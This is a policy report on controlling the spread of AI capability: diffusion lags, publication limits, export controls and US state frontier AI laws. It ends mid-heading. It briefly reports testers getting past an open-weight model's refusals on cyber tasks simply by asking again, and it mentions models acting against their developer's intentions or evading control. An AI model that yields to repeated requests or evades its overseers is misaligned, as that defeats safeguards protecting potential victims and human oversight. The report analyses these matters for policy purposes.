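# Where to place controls on the spread of advanced AI capability: research institutions, deploying firms or the wider ecosystem

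## How AI capability spreads and where it can be controlled

AI capability diffusion means that more actors become able to use or build AI systems that can do a given task. A new capability usually appears first at a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train models at or near the state of the art. Other companies follow within months, and later anyone with suitable hardware can download a model with much the same capability. Most of this spread is welcome because it brings useful tools to hospitals, schools and small firms. But governments worry about it because some capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons, become more dangerous as more people have them.

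Governments and companies have tried to slow or steer the spread of AI capability through rules on publications, chips, customers, model releases and investment. Each rule applies at a control point, which is an actor or stage between research and use where a rule can slow, stop or shape that spread.

### From a research idea to a home computer

An AI model's ability to attack a company's computer network with little human help, for example, starts as a research idea, perhaps a better way of training a model to carry out a long series of actions. Researchers in universities and company laboratories develop such ideas and spread them through papers, blog posts and conversation, and by changing jobs.

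A developer tries the idea in a training run, the long computation that sets a model's weights. The weights are learned numbers, and they are enough to run the model when combined with its architecture. Chip makers, data suppliers and cloud companies that rent out computing power contribute to the run.

At first, only the developer uses a finished model. Two American frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an autumn 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Hosted access comes next. Customers use the model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. Some are deployers, organisations that build the model into their own products and work. The provider can still watch for misuse, block requests, ban a customer or withdraw the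 model.

Once a model has customers, competitors can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. They can also wait to buy the newest training datasets and practice environments, which often sell for far less a few months after the leaders have paid a premium for them. Spies may steal research secrets or the model's weights. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind the leader.

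An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Nobody can reverse the release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the model on private machines where nobody can monitor it.

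The models people usually run at home are weaker than the best open-weight models, so cheap local use is a further step in the spread of capability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the leading public model in autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 65 on a general index of ability. The leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, and Qwen 3.8-27B, a smaller model that users can often run on their own machines, scores 20.

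Testers have tracked the network-attack capability along part of this chain. UK AISI uses a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack from first entry to the final goal. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July 2026, four closed models, available only through their developers, had completed it. That month UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so the result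 applies to small and weakly defended systems.

A single organisation can work at several of the stages. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, divides the field into seven groups of actors: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. Google belongs to at least four of them. It rents out computing power through Google Cloud, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers them to the public as Gemini. Google DeepMind also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, so a rule on open weights would apply to Gemma but not to Gemini.

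A lawmaker who writes a rule for "research institutions" or "deploying firms" therefore has to say which activity triggers it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on models already in use, separates four roles for a similar reason: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and the person, often called a downstream developer, who fine-tunes a model or builds a system around it. A downstream developer's changes may undo the original developer's safety training, even though the original developer complied with every duty at the time of release.

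### What cheaper computation does

The chain matters more because followers don't have to spend as much as the leader. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of this: more actors can afford a given capability (the access effect), and the leaders, with their larger budgets, can reach higher capabilities than before (the performance effect).

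Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, hardware prices stay fixed, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the same capability costs $100 million / *g*ᵗ to train. The cost reaches $1 million when *g*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log(100) / log(*g*).

The answer depends heavily on *g*. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites Ho and colleagues' estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, commonly rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.8 times. The last two rows below use gains of 6 and 60 times a year. The first is above that interval and the second is far above it, so both are best read as faster cases that the estimate does not support.

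| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the cost falls from $100 million to $1 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 7.2 | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval |
| 2.7 times | 4.7 | Their central estimate |
| 3 times | 4.2 | The same, rounded |
| 4.8 times | 2.9 | Fast end of their interval |
| 6 times | 2.6 | Faster case |
| 60 times | 1.1 | Extreme case |

Other evidence leaves the rate uncertain. Kembery also cites a study of image classifiers, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, the same fall in cost would take nearly nine years. He also quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training to a fixed level of capability will fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. That is roughly a factor of 4 each year, but it measures total cost, not efficiency alone. Kembery warns that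 progress could plateau.

Under the performance effect, a leader who still spends $100 million at the end of the period gets what would have cost $10 billion at the start. The newcomer with $1 million has reached the old frontier, but the leader has moved beyond it. Sharing the leaders' newer systems with defenders can help against attackers who have older ones. It helps less where an attack remains hard to stop however good the defender's tools are.

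Rules with a fixed compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply, also become less effective as the computation needed for a given capability falls. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic unit of calculation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would drop below that threshold in a little over two years. Developers can also move computation from training to use, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts.

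However, few actors will wait four years to train a model with a given capability themselves if someone publishes one sooner. When they get the capability depends on how soon after the first system someone releases a downloadable model that matches it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

This delay, which researchers call the diffusion lag, is the time between the first system with a capability and the capability's wide availability, usually in an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures it with an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for measurement error, they resampled the benchmark results many times and counted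 the open model as level with the older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Five per cent is a lenient standard, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

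Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, including any system a company keeps to itself.

In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, but only on cyber attack skills. It gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each, and separately tested them on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months.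 Its testers give the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests and because a model may get stuck there if it plans poorly over long tasks, even if it has the cyber skills. They also didn't try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, which may make the lag look slightly longer than it is.

Whether followers are catching up depends on the measure. On cyber skills, the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that UK AISI found in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, had also described a narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months. Epoch AI found a slight widening, to four months from an average of three in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. It would be rash to read a trend into that one-month difference, because a change of statistical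 standard adds two months.

The cyber figure does not carry over to the newest systems either. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded, and UK AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3 gave an early indication in July. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. UK AISI and CAISI did not publish an estimate of the lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on that one benchmark.

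Press estimates in autumn 2026 of how far open-weight models trail closed ones run from three to nine months, but several of them measure how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The two lags overlap because most leading open-weight models now come from China, but American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 count only towards the first, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average to account for models that American companies hold internally, and labels the addition a personal estimate. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months.

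The "up to nine months" in the Tom's Hardware headline is a forecast of the gap if limits on distillation slow Chinese developers further, and the article gives no source or method for it. The article credits Mozilla with a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and Epoch AI with a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, for the related claim that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

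The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, holds a similar view, based on a calculation reported by ChinaTalk. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin, since it comes largely from published experiments such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

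The best-supported range for the lag in mid-2026 is therefore four to seven months after public release. The lag from a developer's first internal use also includes the wait before release, which outsiders can only guess at.

### Four tests for a control point

To compare controls as different as an export licence and a customer check, we can ask how much of the spread passes through the control point, how many actors somebody must supervise, how long the control would delay the spread, and how much it burdens legitimate users.

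Controls on chips can reach much of the spread of AI capability as long as followers train their own models, because a few firms dominate the supply chain. *Mapping AI Policy* reports that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines. But a group that downloads finished weights needs no training run and far less hardware, so chip controls miss that part of the spread. A rule on hosted access can also be bypassed once an equally good open-weight model exists.

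Enforcement is more practical when there are few actors to supervise. Three cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run most of the computing infrastructure that developers use to train and offer models, and they already measure each customer's usage for billing. End users are far too numerous to supervise this way. Enforcement also depends on how easily violations can be detected, because the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the size of the fine. An inspector can check whether a shipment of chips crossed a border much more easily than whether a company follows its own safety policy. Where new companies can enter easily, a rule that binds only the established ones may send customers to less careful providers.

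The time gained by a control is best measured at the end of the chain through which capability spreads. In a hypothetical case from ChinaTalk, learning from American models is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers. If American companies then hold back each new model for a further six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap between the two may hardly change. On this reasoning, delaying hosted access also delays copying and open weights, but it would not delay a competitor that makes its own discoveries.

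The lag is useful only if society uses it to prepare its defences, which is why some researchers call it an adaptation buffer. A control can also become less effective because of the response it provokes. Limits on chips, for example, give the affected country a reason to make its own chips and train models more efficiently, although analysts disagree about how much of China's progress in either came from the limits.

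Controls near the start of the chain are usually the worst at separating legitimate uses from harmful ones. Chips can be used for many purposes, so an export limit holds back medical research and climate modelling along with weapons work. Controls nearer to the point of use can target a harmful purpose, but they require someone to monitor what people do. Ansari notes that checks on individual requests intrude on privacy in a way that checks on training runs do not. Limits on open-weight models also deprive legitimate users of some benefits. UK AISI, whose staff use such models for safety research, points out that organisations can run them privately, adapt them, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2.

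These tests conflict. Supervision is easiest when power is concentrated in a few companies, but a policy that keeps it concentrated may leave those companies with enough political influence to weaken their supervisors.

### Three threats

How much weight each test deserves depends on who or what the control is meant to stop. A rival state has money, engineers and spies, and will probably build most capabilities itself in time, so the purpose of control is to keep a lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, a government cannot tell when such a control has succeeded. Ordinary law is little use here,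 because no court can compel a foreign government. Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The remaining options are to control physical inputs such as chips and to keep methods and weights secret.

Criminal and terrorist groups rarely have the means to train an advanced model, so they depend on what others offer. A lead in AI capability does not directly protect anyone from them, because a group with a model good enough for its attack doesn't need a better one. The danger depends on when that model becomes available without effective safeguards and whether likely targets are ready by then. Customer checks can hold such a group back while the capability exists only as a hosted service, but they stop working once an equivalent open-weight model is released. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally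 refused a cyber task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Once an equivalent open-weight model is available, much of the protection has to come from the likely targets or from suppliers of whatever else the attack requires.

An accident can happen inside a developer without any capability spreading. While a model is still in internal use, it may act against its developer's intentions, or staff may give it access it should not have. Limits on publication, customers, exports or open weights apply too late or to the wrong people. The developer itself has to test, contain and report, and an outsider has to be able to check that it does. Ansari cites an analysis that found the EU AI Act covers systems in internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what this means for running a model day to day.

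Diffusion still affects the risk of accidents indirectly. With more developers at the frontier, an accident can happen in more places, and competition gives each company a reason to cut corners on safety, but one company may also notice a fault that another has missed. Policies against a rival state can also make accidents more likely. Qian's list of proposed ways to widen the American lead includes letting AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. That would put the most capable and least tested models to work inside the developer, at the stage when outsiders can see the least of them.

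## Publication limits and entity lists for research institutions

A capability starts as a research idea, so the earliest way to slow its spread is to limit the papers, datasets and code that researchers publish. OpenAI tried this with language models in 2019, when it held back parts of GPT-2. A later study traced how other organisations built equivalents of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3.

### GPT-2's staged release

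In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), but at first published only the smallest. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November.

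*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did during those nine months. OpenAI let four research groups, including teams at Cornell University and the University of Texas at Austin, study the model for misuse, bias and ways to detect its text. It also published samples from all four versions so that others could train detection software. Its staff monitored online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage of the announcement, but the people involved showed little technical understanding. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the staff found no clear evidence that anyone was sharing malicious code.

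This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. If few people were able or willing to misuse the model, an immediate release might have been just as safe. The monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it could have missed states and sophisticated criminal groups. Almost no one who might have misused the most capable version had access to it until November.

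Researchers outside OpenAI replicated the model before the company released it in full. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing his replication after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that a malicious group could replicate it too. OpenAI conceded that motivated groups could reproduce its results because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

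A staged release also fails if the weights leak. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### How GPT-3 spread

GPT-3 was much harder to copy. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private, so outsiders could use only the hosted version. Ben Cottier spent much of 2022 tracing how similar models spread, and reported the results in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He consulted about 30 experts and studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of a GPT-3-like model, which required a similar design and at least 10^23 FLOP of training computation.

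Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, but did not publish its paper on it for another year. Meta completed the first successful replication of GPT-3 in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Its model, OPT-175B, scored about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 tests, and Meta let approved researchers download the weights. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried to replicate GPT-3 without success. The 23-month delay was much longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed the leaders in mid-2026, although researchers measured the two delays differently.

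Computing power was the main obstacle, and engineering skill came second. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Total computing cost, including trials | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

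Better chips explain much of the fall in cost, and published methods and free software made the work easier. A larger budget could also make up for some lack of skill. Cottier estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a computing budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, about four people with two years' experience of training large models would have been enough, because they could have afforded more mistakes.

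Publication helped strong and weak followers in different ways. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power. In Cottier's view, they had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. They learned this from OpenAI's papers. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the discovery, with an interval of one to 18 months.

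Weaker organisations gained more from technical details. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months, but it delayed Meta, which had a larger staff and budget, by only two weeks. Full disclosure of a model's training settings saves a replicator roughly 8 per cent of the computing cost.

These are one researcher's estimates from a few similar models, and many are uncertain by a factor of ten. If they are roughly right, a developer that withholds technical details delays its followers by weeks or a few months. It could delay its strongest rivals for longer by hiding that a method works at all, but it can hardly do that while selling the result. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the largest accelerator of its spread, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools.

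Developers can also delay publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays slowed the spread significantly, but he does not estimate by how much.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The value of such a delay depends on who would have used the published work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a way to judge whether a publication helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it.

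An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have learned its contents anyway or cannot apply them. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range of skill Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone depends on what researchers publish. A new insight mainly helps experts who were close to finding it themselves, while code helps less capable groups and trained weights help those who cannot pay for training. Cottier's findings on GPT-3 fit this pattern.

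Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, can build an effective defence, and can spread that defence without too much expense or effort. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. They want researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, since every group could use the same excuse.

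Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw without help. In biology, publication can help attackers more. Nobody has a vaccine for HIV, for example, and research on how to make a similarly intractable virus would give attackers a weapon while doing little to help defenders stop it. The case for publishing would be stronger if scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time. Uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

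Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that the articles left after filtering with their detector were harder to detect. To catch fake voices, a company might also have to monitor its employees' calls.

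The argument fits impersonation better than it fits the network attacks that worry governments in 2026. Software makers can patch a flaw that an AI model finds, but the model can still look for the next one, so the case for publishing flaws does not automatically extend to publishing a model that finds them. Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the benefits of science outside security, such as economic growth, so a paper that fails their test can still be worth publishing.

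### What American export law exempts

A government could not easily enforce such a test through American export law, which exempts most open science. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology abroad and their release to foreign nationals inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the regulations, sets out the exemption in *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

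Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Technology or software from such work is outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. The exemption still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft only to protect its own confidential information, or if publication is briefly delayed to secure a patent.

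The Bureau reasons in *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the results normally appear in the scientific literature, and that published information, apart from certain encryption software, needs no licence. A licence would do little to keep a result from a rival who can read it in a journal. Shevlane and Dafoe list broader benefits of publishing, including faster scientific progress and greater public involvement in science.

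The fundamental research exemption covers results, but not necessarily the means of producing them. Brookhaven National Laboratory tells its researchers that the equipment, software and technology they use may be under export control even when their project counts as fundamental research. If researchers decide to keep a result proprietary, the exemption ends and the regulations can apply to that result. American export law can therefore apply to a company's secret training method even though a university is free to publish a paper on the same method.

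### The listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

The United States has more power over what a foreign institute can buy. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute.

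The US government listed BAAI on the grounds that the institute had acquired and tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The notice does not include the evidence. BAAI called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

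Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI any item the regulations cover, including some items made outside the United States, and officials refuse applications by default. The committee of government departments that runs the list can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has confirmed that the Entity List's licensing rules do not cover collaboration limited to fundamental research. An American professor can still write a paper with staff at BAAI, which is on the list, but may need a licence to send them a server.

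BAAI has remained active since the listing. Two winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, spoke at the opening of its annual conference in June 2026, as Liu Sitong (2026) reported in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*. BAAI also gave out awards there for a programming contest built around FlagOS, an open software project for AI chips. The contest had more than 1,100 participants from around the world, according to BAAI's *Over a Thousand Developers Pursue the Dream of Open Computing* (2026). If such software makes it easier to switch to Chinese chips, it could weaken the effect of American limits. But conferences and contests are a poor measure of research, and BAAI might have produced more or better models with unrestricted access to American hardware.

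Research on other listed institutions gives a better idea of what a listing changes. Lu and Xiao (2025), in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, examined over 300,000 publications from seven Chinese universities with links to the defence industry, all on the list by the end of 2020. Papers written with American institutions increased from 2007 to 2019 and then declined. Papers with other Chinese institutions and with partners in third countries kept increasing until 2023. The universities seem to have replaced their American partners without publishing less. Lu and Xiao, who work at a Chinese university, say they have not yet isolated the effect of the sanctions, and American tariffs, visa refusals and the pandemic came in the same years. They also counted papers without assessing their quality.

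The quality of research may suffer even if its volume does not. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative, a 2018 American policy that made joint research harder and reduced its funding. They compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. The policy reduced the first group's yearly citations by an estimated 6 per cent, with a larger effect on productive researchers in fields that Americans dominate. This comparison is stronger evidence than a count of papers before and after the policy, but it measures the effect of a policy on collaboration, which the Entity List largely does not restrict.

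The evidence on listed companies is contradictory. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that listing increased patent applications and research spending at Chinese companies between 2017 and 2022, while research using international patent records suggests that listing led to fewer and weaker patents. Listing also does not always keep hardware from its targets. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Chinese universities with military links had bought servers containing restricted AI chips, though these universities were not necessarily listed.

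### What controls on universities can still reach

By 2022, universities already played only a minor part in building the largest language models. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, only companies with more than $10 million in capital had publicly developed similar models, alone or with academic or state partners. Tsinghua University, for example, built GLM-130B with the start-up Zhipu AI. In the 2026 comparisons of open and closed models, the leading systems all came from companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

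Companies were also gaining stronger reasons for secrecy. In all of Cottier's case studies, the developers published the model's architecture and details of its training, but released code, data and weights much less often. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less on average in the following years. He expected them to protect their lead and their intellectual property, and to avoid regulation and blame for misuse.

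Where the decisive methods are company secrets, a limit on university papers cannot stop those methods from spreading through job changes, spying or independent discovery. To slow the spread, Cottier proposes that companies invest more in security and discuss privately which findings to withhold. He sees only a 20 per cent chance that well-prepared talks would lead the top developers to publish even one fewer major insight a year.

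Publication limits would do little against a rival state that can make the same discoveries, or against criminal groups that wait for a finished model. They would mainly slow well-funded groups just behind the leaders, and only if the leaders kept the same findings secret. The case for restraint is stronger for a narrow result that attackers could use directly, such as instructions for making an untreatable pathogen.

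An entity listing can do more against a university or institute that needs American chips for military work, because it restricts equipment rather than ideas. But BAAI is only one part of China's AI research. The heads of Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI took part in a discussion at its June 2024 conference, and restricting BAAI does not by itself restrict their companies.

### The costs to science and safety research

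Institutions may also restrict more than the law requires. In March 2026, NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on AI, announced that it would refuse papers from researchers at any organisation under American sanctions. Its earlier rule had applied to a much narrower list. China's largest federation for technology professionals called a boycott, and NeurIPS withdrew the new rule and apologised that same week, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now excludes only people and institutions on the narrower list and those affiliated with them, because American law prohibits providing them with services such as peer review.

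The damage continued after the rule ended. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and that some Chinese researchers refused to help oversee the review of papers.

Work on AI safety depends on some of the same contacts. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that the BAAI listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks. Joint work on those risks can remain legal as fundamental research, but after the NeurIPS episode, a cautious university may not want to rely on that exemption.

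Secrecy about models also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in them. OpenAI's partnerships over GPT-2 were one way to reduce this problem, since they let researchers study the larger versions before the public had them. But each partnership took extensive negotiation, and OpenAI announced only four. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness also lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. When a developer publishes less and chooses who may test its models, outsiders have to rely more on what it tells them about its own safety.

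## Frontier AI laws on the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws apply at an earlier stage than rules on customers or exports, because some duties cover models that a developer still uses only in-house.

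### What the three laws require

The three laws follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model. Most of SB 53's duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. These are developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York and Illinois, a company also has to meet both the compute and revenue tests to count as large.

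| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue trigger for most duties | More than $500 million | The same | The same |
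| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". California's law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They include how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it would apply if so, and how it protects unreleased model weights.

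A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user.

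Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside testers were involved. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. California and Illinois also forbid developers from retaliating against staff who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

None of the laws sets a minimum standard for a framework, so a company could promise very little and still comply. But the state can seek a fine if the company breaks a promise in its own framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

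Illinois adds an outside auditor, who will have to report each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must then publish a redacted copy. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

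A developer could pass such an audit by following a weak framework. The audit still makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise, which matters because the fines are small. Even a $3 million fine is only 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the main duties begin, and the largest developers earn far more.

None of the laws names the companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. This estimate is only a rough guide because they did not apply the states' tests. An official count should be possible once New York and Illinois publish the names of the large developers that file the statements required from 2027.

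New York's law changed considerably before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill was not specific enough, and the amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some descriptions still include tests from the older version. For New York, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a minimum computing cost of $100 million and a threshold of 100 victims, neither of which appears in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

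### Whether federal law will override them

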